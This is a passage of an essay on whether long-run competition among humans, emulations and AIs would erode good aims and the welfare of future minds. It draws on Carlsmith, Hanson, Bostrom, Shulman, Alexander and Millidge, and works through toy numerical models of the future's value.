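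Moral constraints are the most familiar handicap. If one side will lie, cheat and steal and the other won't, the honest side has fewer strategies, and s falls whenever dishonesty helps. If dishonesty helps in everyday trade, the loss recurs. If it helps only occasionally, the honest side may lose just once, but it could lose everything to a successful coup. People with bad aims can have scruples too, as Carlsmith acknowledged when a questioner pressed him. But the side with good aims has to do well against every serious rival, and some rivals will have no scruples.

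Some winning strategies might be harmful in themselves, by requiring suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Agents with good aims can refuse to use them, which lowers s, or copy them, which lowers d. In the earlier case of mildly harmful competition, u and s are both 0.5, d is −0.1 and the future is worth 0.20. If that harm comes from a strategy everyone has adopted, and agents with good aims refuse to use it, s might fall to 0.3 and d rise to −0.05. The future would then be worth 0.125, so refusing would make it worse. But if the strategy were five times as harmful, refusing would be better, giving a value of 0.025 rather than 0.

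Optimists sometimes note that liberal democracies have been doing well in competition with dictatorships. Carlsmith thinks that about a century of evidence tells us little about which of all possible political systems would be most competitive. This seems right, especially since free societies may have succeeded partly because they needed willing, educated human workers, whom machines could replace.

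Agents with good aims may also have vulnerable dependants. Humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and a side that wants to keep them alive has to protect them from weapons that would hardly affect a machine. Having such dependants lowers s, because shelters use up resources and rivals can take hostages. Protection takes the largest share of resources while everyone lives on one planet. Once a civilisation owns thousands of star systems, guarding one of them takes a tiny share of its resources, though a hostage is just as valuable to an enemy as before.

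Persuasion can lower s even if no group conquers or outgrows another. If people with good aims lose a net 0.1 per cent of their number to a more attractive creed each year, 37 per cent remain after a thousand years and under 1 per cent after five thousand. Nobody knows whether good or bad aims spread more easily this way, and it may well be easier to persuade people to be kind than to be cruel. An agent could protect its aims by refusing to listen to arguments, but then it couldn't discover its own moral mistakes.

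Unreflective agents may seize an opportunity while their rivals are still asking whether it is right. For example, they may launch probes while another civilisation delays its own to debate the ethics. Some will later regret what they did by their own standards, but by then they may own the territory. Their speed lowers s, and it can lower d too, because agents who don't ask whether their workers suffer are more likely to use workers who suffer. The loss happens once if reflective agents can act first and reflect later, but it recurs if every new technology raises a new moral question.

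Carlsmith conceded that testing good aims against every possible aim is slightly unfair, since a critic can always invent a rival with some advantage. Locusts are one such invented rival, and good aims don't need to beat them if real competition never produces them. But Carlsmith also described how competition could produce them. An agent that begins to enjoy power for its own sake will spend less of it on other things, so selection will favour each small step from wanting power as a means to wanting it as an end.

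### The price of staying the same

The remaining handicap on Carlsmith's list is the effort needed to prevent value drift, which has become the main reason given for thinking that competition will shape aims indefinitely. Every agent that grows has to make successors, whether copies, upgrades or distant colonies. An agent that wants a universe of happy people has to check that each successor still wants this, while one that is content for any capable successor to have power can skip the check and expand sooner.

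Error correction keeps copies exact, so most of the slowdown comes from redesign. If checking each new design slows an agent by 1 per cent and there are twenty redesigns before technology stops improving, its share falls from a half to about 45 per cent. After 500 redesigns, its share is the same 0.65 per cent as before. The argument is therefore much more worrying if minds keep changing than if they soon reach a final form.

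Those who expect continuing selection point to history. Many colonies broke away from the countries that founded them, yet some became extremely influential and spread much of their founders' culture. The states that police their citizens' opinions most strictly are not the most powerful ones today. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because no government has ever been able to copy its values accurately into the next generation, however hard it tried. Whether a colony's influence counts as success also depends on what its founder wanted to spread. A founder who wanted to spread a particular religion has not succeeded if the colony spreads the founder's language but abandons the religion.

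Selection also doesn't favour total carelessness about successors, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it leaves few agents of its own kind. Selection should therefore favour some intermediate degree of stability, and less of it where there are new territories or new kinds of mind to exploit, because recklessness brings greater gains there and checking successors is harder.

If this is right, rigid bad aims are at a disadvantage too. A paperclip maximiser must ensure that its successors care about paperclips, so it spends resources on checking them, just as the Eudaimonians do. The winners would be creatures whose aims change more easily and who care about a broad range of successors, perhaps including some we would like. One advocate of this view compared them to an unknown alien species and guessed that a future they controlled would be about 10 per cent as good as one in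 which humans stay in control. The number isn't based on a calculation, but it shows that someone can think continuing competition is much less bad than paperclips and still expect it to lose most of the value.

### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know in plain and abstract terms that what they value is having more descendants. Evolution has so far given us a jumble of habits and desires that led to children in the environments where our ancestors lived. These can fail when conditions change. For example, a desire for sex leads to far fewer children once people have contraception. An agent that knows it wants descendants can work out what to do in any environment.

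Hanson thinks this holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under almost any social order. If mobs punish people who break their rules, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who are good at influencing it. In each case the good behaviour is a means to having descendants, and it will last only as long as it helps people have them.

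He applies the same reasoning to altruism. Somebody who builds a useful bridge helps civilisation, but if building it leaves them with fewer descendants or imitators than their rivals, there will be fewer bridge-builders in future. Similarly, an idea's popularity won't last unless it also helps the people and habits that spread it. If your actions make the colour purple more popular but leave behind fewer people like you, purple will eventually decline too.

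Hanson's position is closer to Christiano's than it seems. Hanson claims that evolved creatures act roughly as if they wanted descendants, at least in the environments where selection has shaped them. Christiano's patient altruist also acts this way, because she needs capable successors to create happy lives later. Selection cannot favour an agent that wants descendants for their own sake over the altruist until she starts using her resources to create those lives.

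When she does, her share of the population will fall, as *On Evolved Values* says of anyone who puts less weight on reproduction. Hanson counts this as losing the evolutionary game. But if she has waited until the frontier closed and then filled a galaxy with happy people who can defend themselves, she has got what she wanted, even though nobody imitates her. So the disagreement depends mainly on whether a safe time to spend ever arrives. If it doesn't, Hanson is right about everything that affects s in practice.

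Hanson raises a separate challenge, based on simplicity. An altruist has to remember why she is accumulating resources and check at each stage that accumulating them is still the best plan. An agent that wants descendants can skip this. The difference could be large for humans, who get distracted and rationalise, but it might be negligible for a machine that can store its purpose in a few lines and check its reasoning.

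A reader of Hanson's later post raised a different difficulty by asking what we would want to reproduce. Most parents would not be pleased to have a million children who were mindless frogs, so wanting descendants already involves some view of what a descendant should be like. If that view requires honesty or understanding, valuing descendants preserves more than reproduction alone. But a demanding definition of a descendant is harder to satisfy than a loose one, so selection would probably loosen it, for the same reason that it favours agents who don't check their successors' values.

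Hanson sees two possible ways out. One is that there may be several stable arrangements, and that in some of them the agents that reproduce most also happen to promote other things worth having, though he doubts that such an arrangement would last. The other is to stop evolution, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. He thinks this would risk a slow decay and isn't worth it.

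In *More On Evolved Values*, he partly changes his mind. He suggests that the conscious mind is less like a ruler than a press secretary, in that it tries to make a good impression on others. Agents need allies, and they declare different values to show which allies they support. Even highly evolved creatures might therefore hold things sacred and say so sincerely, and their values might look less alien than he had thought.

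This is less reassuring than it appears, because declared values raise s only if they affect how agents use their resources, and Hanson's creatures would still, at some level, want long-term evolutionary impact. But he adds that the gap between what agents say and what they do has to shrink as others get better at watching them. A closely watched creature that claimed to value happy lives might therefore have to create some.

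### How much altruism would remain

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, takes a middle position in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013). He accepts that far-sighted altruists could compete with other seekers of power, so selection need not eliminate altruism. But he expects it to remove much of today's altruism. Many people help strangers or animals because of emotions that evolved for other purposes, and they help now, without any plan for keeping power. Christiano's argument doesn't cover them, because it applies only to altruists who are willing to wait.

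Tomasik also doubts that patience would give altruists much of an advantage. Corporations and rich people have shorter horizons than someone who thinks about the next million years, but they are highly strategic and already influential. He can't see how caring about the distant future would help anyone displace them. Altruists might try to shape advanced AI early, but wealthy egoists and armed forces are already investing in it too.

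Selfish people could become as patient as altruists if they lived long enough. Christiano expected wishes about one's own future to disappear because people die, but an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has reason to care about the state of the galaxy in a million years. Selection for patience would then favour egoists as well as altruists. This is a strong reply, because the technology that would let altruists preserve their aims might also let egoists live that long.

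Tomasik distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because people can often construct equally convincing arguments for opposite conclusions. His starting guess is that the balance between altruism and egoism in the far future will resemble the balance among powerful people today, some of whom are fairly altruistic and many mildly altruistic but mostly self-interested. He expects particular values to drift unpredictably even without much selection, as human values have in recent centuries. Birth rates had little to do with those changes, apart from exceptions like the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children.

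If altruists stay a minority, s is below one half, and on a linear view the future falls short of most of its possible value unless egoists also produce a great deal of good. Mild altruism might be enough to make them do so if their selfish wants have a limit. Someone who owned a galaxy but needed only one star system for a perfect life could give the rest away at no personal loss, so even a faint concern for others would determine how billions of stars were used. But an egoist who wanted to live as long as physics allows could use the energy of all those stars, and such an egoist has more reason to keep accumulating than one satisfied with a single system.

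## Whether the most efficient minds would be conscious and happy

If competition never eases and uses nearly all resources, u is close to zero and the value of the future is roughly d, no matter who owns the resources. That value would then depend on how many of the competing minds are conscious and whether their lives are good.

### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, challenged what he called the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep improving things because it has already produced minds, language and science. He pointed out that our history would look the same to us even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, because those planets would have no observers. He then described two futures in which technology and complexity keep growing while everything we value disappears. He claimed only that we have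 no strong reason to rule out either.

Both could begin with uploading. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and map its neurons and connections, and a computer would then run the map. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. At one doubling a week, a single upload would have about 4.5 quadrillion copies after a year. No economy could grow that fast, so income per upload would fall until it barely paid for the hardware.

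In a future Bostrom calls "the mindless outsourcers", scientists learn to separate the parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An upload finds that renting an arithmetic module is cheaper than keeping its own. Next it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and lose to their rivals over time.

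The result could be a society of structures far more intricate than a brain, with nobody in it whose welfare matters. Bostrom compares these structures to companies and states, which most of us value only for what they do for people. He thinks a mind matters just as much if it runs on silicon, so he does not object to machines replacing biological humans, but he thinks it would be a catastrophe if none of those machines were conscious.

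In the other future, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship for their own sake, and a taste for these things helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. But the fittest worker of the future might do only dull, repetitive work that raises some measure of output in the eighth decimal place.

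Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic", and contrasts them with fitness-maximisers, which use resources only to help themselves spread. Eudaemonic agents value much the same things as Shulman's Eudaimonians, but pursue them during the competition, while the Eudaimonians wait until it ends. An upload that followed the Eudaimonians' plan could rent mindless modules until then, so a universe with no conscious beings might be only temporary.

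Fitness-maximisers might take the eudaemonic agents' resources until none of those agents are left. Or the eudaemonic agents might keep everything they own but have an ever smaller share of a growing world. Bostrom considers both outcomes disasters because they waste resources that could have served better purposes. That is right on a linear view, but on a bounded view a prosperous minority might be enough. Bostrom also allows that mindless robots could help the minority by enlarging the economy. If the robots cut the eudaemonic agents' share from 100 per cent to 10 per cent but made the economy a hundred times larger, those agents would have ten times as much as before.

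### Why art and jokes used to pay

People have always spent time on activities with no obvious practical use, and one explanation is that these activities are hard-to-fake signals of a person's qualities. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer enormous tails get healthy mates. Likewise, someone who can compose a funny song on the spot probably has a quick mind, and someone who can throw a lavish party probably has resources and allies. If future agents also need to prove their qualities to one another, some art and play might survive.

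Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads that reproduce by copying don't need. Second, better ways of proving one's qualities may appear. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off pointless. Third, many costly displays aren't worth having. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed much of their own wealth.

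The point about auditors seems the most damaging, because it applies even where agents have plenty to prove. But an auditor can only certify a quality that somebody knows how to measure, such as a borrower's wealth. Publishers still have to read a novel to judge it. So display might last longest for abilities like originality, which are also among those we value most. Social emotions may also survive if they help agents cooperate.

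An experiment with viral RNA shows how far selection can strip something down. *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay on Kaj Sotala's website, describes how the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strand no longer had to make a protein coat, so any part that didn't help with copying slowed it down. After 74 generations, it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. The essay predicts that as technology removes the constraints that made human traits useful, selection will strip down minds in the same way.

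The analogy is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Spiegelman's dish supplied everything the RNA needed, so copying was the only task left. Rival superintelligences in an economy would need elaborate abilities to do its many hard tasks. We should expect competition to remove whatever those tasks don't require, but that doesn't settle whether the tasks require consciousness or joy.

### Does consciousness earn its keep?

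Competition would select for or against consciousness only if consciousness affected what minds can do or the resources they need to run. People disagree about whether it affects either.

One view is that being conscious is handling information in a certain way, perhaps by making it available to memory, planning and speech all at once. If competitive minds need to handle information this way, they will be conscious whatever their hardware, and no unconscious rival will outcompete them. Another view is that consciousness is part of how the brain solves certain problems, which could also be solved without it. Engineers often find a different solution from nature's first. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, but their aeroplane did not flap its wings. A third possibility is that consciousness has no effects and arises in anything sufficiently like a brain. Competition would then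 select neither for nor against it, and it would last only as long as efficient minds stayed brain-like.

Bostrom (2014) doubts that the most efficient minds would be conscious and happy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, he argues that even if the first machine minds are conscious emulations of human brains, competition could easily produce designs that are less and less like brains, including AI systems built from scratch and emulations that have modified themselves many times. He thinks this could remove almost all value from the future.

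Where incomes are near subsistence, even a very small extra cost of being conscious is enough to price conscious workers out. Suppose a mindless program does a job on hardware that rents for 100 credits a day, and a conscious worker needs hardware that rents for 101. Competition pushes the wage down to about 100, and the conscious worker can't pay the rent. In a rich society she could treat her consciousness as a luxury and pay the extra credit from savings, but at subsistence she has none.

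Unconscious processes can clearly do some mental work. Few people think a calculator feels anything, and humans do many practised tasks, like tying shoelaces, with hardly any conscious attention. This supports Bostrom's story about arithmetic modules more than his story about executive modules. We seem to need conscious attention most when a problem is unfamiliar and we have to combine many kinds of knowledge, and this may be the last thing anyone could outsource. AI systems that reason about a wide range of subjects would be better evidence if we knew they weren't conscious, but nobody has a reliable test for this.

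Bostrom points out that outsourcing might not go very far. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive module, in which case the most efficient unit could still be roughly the size of a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this once modules can exchange huge amounts of data and no longer have to fit the wiring of a brain.

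If consciousness is mainly useful for unfamiliar problems, it would become less useful as those problems ran out. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, imagines a competitive economy that has reached the physical limits of technology. Its agents are tiny and extremely fast, and nearly all of them act on reflex. A distant observer might mistake their trade for a strange new kind of physics.

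The post's title comes from Bostrom's phrase for a magnificent society with no conscious beings in it, "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander offers what he calls a very faint hope that a mindless economy might still contain minds as a by-product. Patterns might form in the economy's activity, as they do in simple computer simulations, and some might copy themselves, evolve and eventually think. The agents underneath would be as unaware of these patterns as our atoms are of us. Alexander admits that the second half of the post is crackpottery, and it would be rash to count on this happening.

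Human emulations may keep their consciousness and other human traits for a while because nobody knows how to remove them. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan (*When Simulations Replace Reality*) that emulations would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave us. They would therefore have mostly the same range of desires as we do, including some that no longer served any function. Human traits would become easier to remove as engineers learned to read the code.

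### What efficient motivation would feel like

Bostrom warns against inferring that emulated workers, if conscious, would hate working without a break and never seeing their families again just because most of us would. The digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could easily change their mood. In the unregulated economy Bostrom considers, the owners of capital would choose the workers' moods to get the highest return, so how happy the workers are would depend on which moods make them most productive.

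Surveys of people today are somewhat encouraging. Across the world, most people call themselves quite or very happy, averaging about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently felt various good and bad emotions, the balance comes to about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Perhaps moderate happiness makes human-like minds work well. But what helped hunter-gatherers may not help modified emulations working in virtual offices. Bostrom suggests that people may be cheerful partly because cheerfulness once showed others that they were healthy, popular and doing well. If so, we may be happier than is efficient, and our cheerfulness would fade once it no longer worked as a signal.

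Bostrom also considers whether happy workers might waste effort on fanciful ideas, while anxious ones kept working and made fewer mistakes. He imagines running on a steep treadmill, exhausted, with the next break 49 years away and death coming at that break. He also describes emulations that work in mountaintop palaces or on beaches, since virtual scenery costs little, and never suffer hunger or disease. If joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive state for most jobs, their world could be close to paradise. He claims only that we don't know which of these futures to expect.

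A toy example gives some idea of what efficiency alone might favour. Suppose that stronger feelings take more energy to produce, and that pleasure takes as much energy as equally strong pain. A worker makes 90, 100 or 110 parts in a shift, each equally often, and learns from feeling better when she makes more. Her designer could give her 0, 10 or 20 units of pleasure for these results, which uses 30 units of feeling over three typical shifts. Or her designer could give her 10 units of pain for 90 parts, nothing for 100, and 10 units of pleasure for 110. This keeps the same differences between results but uses only 20 units. Of the schemes that keep those differences, this one takes the least energy, and its pleasures and pains cancel out.

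Pleasure and pain don't cancel out if the results are lopsided. Suppose a worker guards a reactor, where 99 shifts in 100 are uneventful and one brings a disaster that calls for a signal of 1,000 units. The most efficient scheme gives her no signal on normal shifts and 1,000 units of pain after a disaster, an average of −10 per shift. A prospector who finds nothing on 99 days and a fortune on the hundredth would get 1,000 units of pleasure that day, an average of +10 per day. So if motivation works like this, average welfare depends on whether the economy consists mostly of avoiding rare disasters or of searching for rare successes.

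Shulman used similar reasoning about animals to explain why our worst pains seem stronger than our best pleasures. An animal loses all its future chances to reproduce when it dies, but gains far less from mating once. As an example of the imbalance between pain and pleasure, Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* notes that hardly any of us would accept some minutes of torture in exchange for equally long joy of any kind.

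Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argued that this is an accident of our evolution and not a fact about minds in general. He imagined hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy (hedonium) and hardware designed to do the same for pain (dolorium). By symmetry, he expected the two to be equally efficient. Future pleasures could then be as great as future pains.

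Knutsson (2017) objected that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. We wouldn't know how to compare the energy efficiency of fear and pride, for example, because we have no units for either. One candidate is the smallest difference a person can notice, but a machine that produced a huge number of barely noticeable differences might not seem to be suffering severely. Knutsson added that even if machines that produce pleasure and machines that produce pain were equally efficient, the ones that produce pain might be easier to build.

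These are reasonable objections, but Shulman's symmetry is of limited help to the optimist for a more basic reason. It concerns what someone could achieve by aiming at pleasure, and competition isn't aimed at pleasure. The symmetry removes one reason to expect minds in an efficient economy to be miserable, but it gives no reason to expect them to be happy.

Magnus Vinding, who favours giving priority to suffering, takes the animal evidence more pessimistically. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, he argues that if intense suffering was useful in past competition, it may be useful in future competition. Designers who wanted the most motivated workers might even use the most intense suffering possible. This is plausible for minds that face sudden ruin, as the reactor guard does. But designers have less need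 to terrify workers if they can give them a reliable instruction to avoid disasters. Bostrom similarly thinks pleasure and pain might disappear from advanced machines, because explicitly stated goals could motivate them better.

A kinder design would use "gradients of bliss", in which the worker always feels wonderful but feels slightly better when things go well. In the toy example, she might get 100, 110 or 120 units of pleasure. She would learn just as much, but the scheme would use 330 units of feeling instead of 20, so a competitive employer would reject it. If strong feelings required no extra resources, however, the employer would have no reason to prefer either scheme, and even slight concern for the workers would be enough to favor the kinder one. An article about why organisms feel both pleasure and pain, also on Reducing Suffering, leaves open whether such minds are possible and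 expresses doubt that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to build them.

### When d changes sign

In the accounting model, much depends on these details. Suppose competition uses 95 per cent of all resources and agents with valuable goals hold half of the rest, so u·s is 0.025. Suppose also that a fifth of the competitive resources run conscious workers, while the other four-fifths go to mines, power stations and mindless software. If h is the workers' average welfare per unit of resource, on the same scale as d, then d is 0.2·h.

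Suppose the workers spend 70 per cent of their time mildly content, at 0.1, and 30 per cent under strain, at −0.1. Their average welfare is 0.04, so d is 0.008. If the strain were three times as intense, average welfare would fall to −0.02 and d to −0.004. A visitor who asked the workers at random moments how they felt would still usually hear that they were content, but the economy as a whole would be doing more harm than good.

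| What the workers are like | h | d | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not conscious | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Mostly content, mild strain | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| Mostly content, severe strain | −0.02 | −0.004 | 0.021 |
| Joyfully eager | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| On the treadmill | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.07 |

If the workers are on the treadmill, the future is worse than extinction, even though agents with good goals still hold half of what competition leaves. The joyful future is by far the best of the five, but its value is well below one half.

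These scores assume a linear view. On the bounded view on which good and bad are scored separately, mild strain across billions of galaxies could make even the outcome in the second row a disaster.

### Hanson's crowded world

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a detailed forecast of a society of emulated people, or "ems". In Alexander's summary of its economics (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2016), a company with a thousand vacancies for programmers can fill them with a thousand copies of one brilliant, hard-working person. Wages fall until they just cover the cost of the hardware. The population soon reaches trillions, and most of it descends from a small number of exceptional workers.

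Hanson does not think these workers would be unhappy. They would never be hungry or ill, and their virtual homes could be as splendid as they liked. Most would be copies of people who love their work. Employers could also give them the memory of a good life. For example, an em might spend every day on holiday while a thousand new copies each worked for twenty-four hours and were then deleted. Every copy would remember almost nothing but holidays. But only about one em in a thousand would be on holiday at any moment, so anyone who thinks welfare consists of moment-by-moment experience should judge this world almost entirely by what the work feels like.

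Alexander accepts that such a world is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds if everyone in it really is happy to work eighteen hours a day. He objects that people value more than comfort and contentment. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food, and readers still recoil from it. He grants that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are his, and he sees no reason to give them up because his descendants won't share them.

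He also doubts that the ems would stay as human as Hanson describes. Even Hanson expects some to suppress their sexual desire because it takes up time. Alexander expects this to happen within minutes, and other edits to follow. Employers could give ems a perfected stimulant that stopped their minds from wandering. They could also control when a worker felt rewarded, which Alexander considers more abject than slavery. If 99 per cent of people were horrified, employers could still copy the 1 per cent who didn't mind. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book, similarly notes that selection might favour minds that like conditions close to slavery.

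Alexander illustrates where this leads with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. If algorithms replaced the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, profits would rise. Banks that lend only to grow could then replace the shareholders, and lorries that carry materials between factories could replace the customers. The economy could go on building mines and settling planets, but it would no longer serve anyone. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land, and he sees the ems as an early stage of it.

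Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander had too little respect for how useful human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and breaks aren't only a matter of motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to people who build relationships, which love and sex help them do. Hanson argued that because these traits evolved to help our ancestors compete, it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to start from nothing. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding full-time job and wrote long essays in his spare time, was the kind of person employers would want to copy, more or less unchanged.

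Hanson's reply is convincing about the first ems, because their designers would barely understand the brain, and removing a part whose function nobody understands is usually a bad idea. It is much less convincing about later ems. A commenter under the reply pointed out that an em doing the same work with 10 per cent less processing power could take over a whole industry, and that researchers could earn a fortune from a small licence fee. Designers would have a strong incentive to find out which parts of love and play were useful and discard the rest. Hanson said he could offer no long-term assurances. His em era lasts only a year or two in ordinary time, although fast ems would experience it as thousands of years.

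The two writers are therefore partly describing different periods, and Alexander's forecast matters more for the very long run. If the Ascended Economy has no conscious members, or if its conscious members are contented, he thinks it could be morally neutral, and ordinary people might live comfortably beside it on their investments. On this account, d is about zero, and any value comes from the small share of resources that those people own.

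They also disagree about welfare. Hanson's ems have good lives if feeling good is enough, and so do workers with their reward switches held down. Contented drudges may have poor lives if a good life also needs love, independence or a variety of activities. Hanson thinks most of us already reject part of this second view, since many of the people we most admire are workaholics. That is a fair point against anyone who values only leisure. But the workaholics we admire mostly chose their work and could stop, whereas a mind that someone has edited to think about nothing else could not.

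This assumes that ems have welfare. The economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that Hanson had quietly built the whole book on the assumption that ems are as human as we are. Caplan thought a neutral author would have given half the pages to the lives of biological humans in the same period. If Caplan's doubts are justified, Hanson's trillions of workers add no value to the future.

People who agree about how much welfare each life contains can still disagree about which population is better. Suppose a trillion ems have lives barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, while the same resources could have supported ten billion people at 50. Someone who adds up welfare prefers the ems, because their total is a trillion rather than 500 billion, while someone who cares about the average prefers the people, because theirs is 50 rather than 1. On a third view, a life improves the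 world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 2, each em counts as −1, so the world of ems is worse than an empty one.

Commenters on Overcoming Bias argued over the same choice. One thought that poor people today have good lives on the whole, and could not see how it would be better if they had never existed. Another answered that we should ask how many would choose not to have been born if that made everyone else better off. A third raised a problem with hoping that numbers alone will make the crowded world good enough. If the aim is to maximise total welfare, poor descendants would add little compared with machines built to be happy and packed by the million into giant mines. So the total view, though the most favourable to Hanson's world, is also the one on which that world falls furthest short of what the same resources could have produced.

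## When competition rewards cooperation and attachment

Humans have friendship, play and love because of competition, so an optimist may ask why competition should now eliminate them, even if a rival could be more efficient without them. timtyler argued along these lines in 2012. A commenter on the second dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel added that evolution tends to produce large cooperative systems because game theory favours them, and that this is why they dominate the biosphere.

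Competition can reward cooperation, since every animal is made up of cooperating cells. But ants in a colony also cooperate closely, and few people would think that a universe full of ant colonies had captured most of the future's value. The optimistic case depends on competition rewarding a kind of cooperation worth having, and continuing to reward it when the competitors are no longer much like us.

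### What farming did for farmers

The spread of farming is a useful test, because competition drove it and it changed nearly everything about how people lived. Farming could support more people, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Assadi describes how hunter-gatherers then had to move away, take up farming or die, until, after thousands of years, almost everyone was a farmer.

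Early farmers seem to have been worse off than the foragers they outcompeted. Studies that Assadi cites found that they were more malnourished and diseased, and the writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it. A very small difference in growth rates would have been enough for farming to take over. If the farming population grew only 0.1 per cent a year faster than the foraging one, nobody would have noticed in a lifetime, but over 5,000 years the ratio of farmers to foragers would have risen almost 150-fold.

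We know about these people's health mainly from their skeletons. Hunger and illness in childhood can stunt growth and leave defects in tooth enamel, and some long infections scar the bones, so researchers can compare the remains of foragers with those of farmers. But the comparison can mislead, because bones scar only if the person survives the infection long enough. Suppose an illness strikes forty children in a hundred in each of two villages, and those in the hungrier village all die quickly, while those in the better-fed village all recover with bones scarred for life. The skeletons from the better-fed village would then look less healthy.

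Ages at death can mislead too. If half of all people die at 5 and half at 45, the average life lasts 25 years. But if births have been rising by 1 per cent a year, the people dying at 5 come from larger generations than those dying at 45, and the average age at death in the cemetery falls to about 21. Farmers could therefore look shorter-lived than foragers just because they were having more children.

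These problems make the size of the decline uncertain. But they do little to support the argument from evolution, because farming could have spread through farmers outnumbering other groups, whether it improved people's health or damaged it. How bad the change was also depends, as with Hanson's ems, on whether we count total or average welfare, because farming supported many more people.

It also depends on the end date we choose. Farming eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, so an optimist can say that these gains justified thousands of years of hunger. That may be right, but recent prosperity may not show where competition normally leads. One reason Assadi gives is that average incomes are now far above subsistence and still rising. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, this growth must end, and population may then catch up.

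The other is that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to weed out uncompetitive practices. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and these countries would be more competitive with cheaper energy. If technology stopped changing, rivals would have time to outcompete countries that make such choices.

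The farming record refutes the claim that whatever wins must be good for the winners. But we can't learn from it whether competition turns out well if it runs long enough, and it covers only one kind of competitor. Every competing society consisted of people who aged, had roughly similar abilities, couldn't copy themselves and relied on one another for food and safety. If those traits explain why competition produced kindness, we can infer little from the past about competitors without them.

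### Why rivals might come to care for each other

In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out which facts matter. He began with plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, and further improvements bring diminishing returns. A species that becomes common also creates openings for others, including enemies that specialise in exploiting it. Plankton presumably value nothing, as Millidge admits, so this shows only that fierce competition doesn't have to make everything the same.

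Millidge argued that human values have traceable origins. Affection and love bind allies who will help each other in trouble. Play and curiosity get animals to explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Envy is useful too, because it turns people against anyone becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Many animals have versions of these drives, which suggests to Millidge that a society of AIs might develop something similar.

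Societies then built more abstract ideas, such as duty, honour and justice, on top of the drives. Each generation teaches them to the next because they help large groups work together. Liberalism, on this account, is a social technology that lets people with different beliefs trade and live side by side without fighting. Millidge adds that AI systems trained on human writing already understand such ideas well, so they would not have to develop them from scratch.

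Millidge also has little faith in slack, the spare resources that Carl worried about in 2012. He thinks that agents free of competitive pressure mostly drift, and that most directions they could drift in lead to things we don't value either.

Competition doesn't produce cooperation everywhere, and Millidge set out the conditions it needs. He also considered how AIs might change them.

| Condition | Why it supports cooperation | What might change among AIs |
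|---|---|---|
| Many agents of roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one of them | One agent could outgrow all the others together |
| Gains from working together | Both sides profit from trade | Agents with one narrow goal each may have little to trade |
| Agents can cheat, but others can usually stop them | Honesty and anger at cheats are useful | If nobody could cheat, these values would have no use |
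| Memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | AIs could remember everything for ever |
| Good communication | Agents can make plans and settle disputes | AIs could exchange thoughts directly, or merge |
| Limited computing power | A rule like "don't steal" is cheaper than working out every case | A powerful enough agent could work out every case |

The condition on power can hold even when one agent is stronger than each of the others. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any other agent from being more powerful than all the others combined. If nine agents have a strength of 1 and a tenth has a strength of 3, the tenth can beat any one of the others but not all nine together, so it has reason to keep on good terms with them. At a strength of 10, it could beat all nine together and would no longer have that reason.

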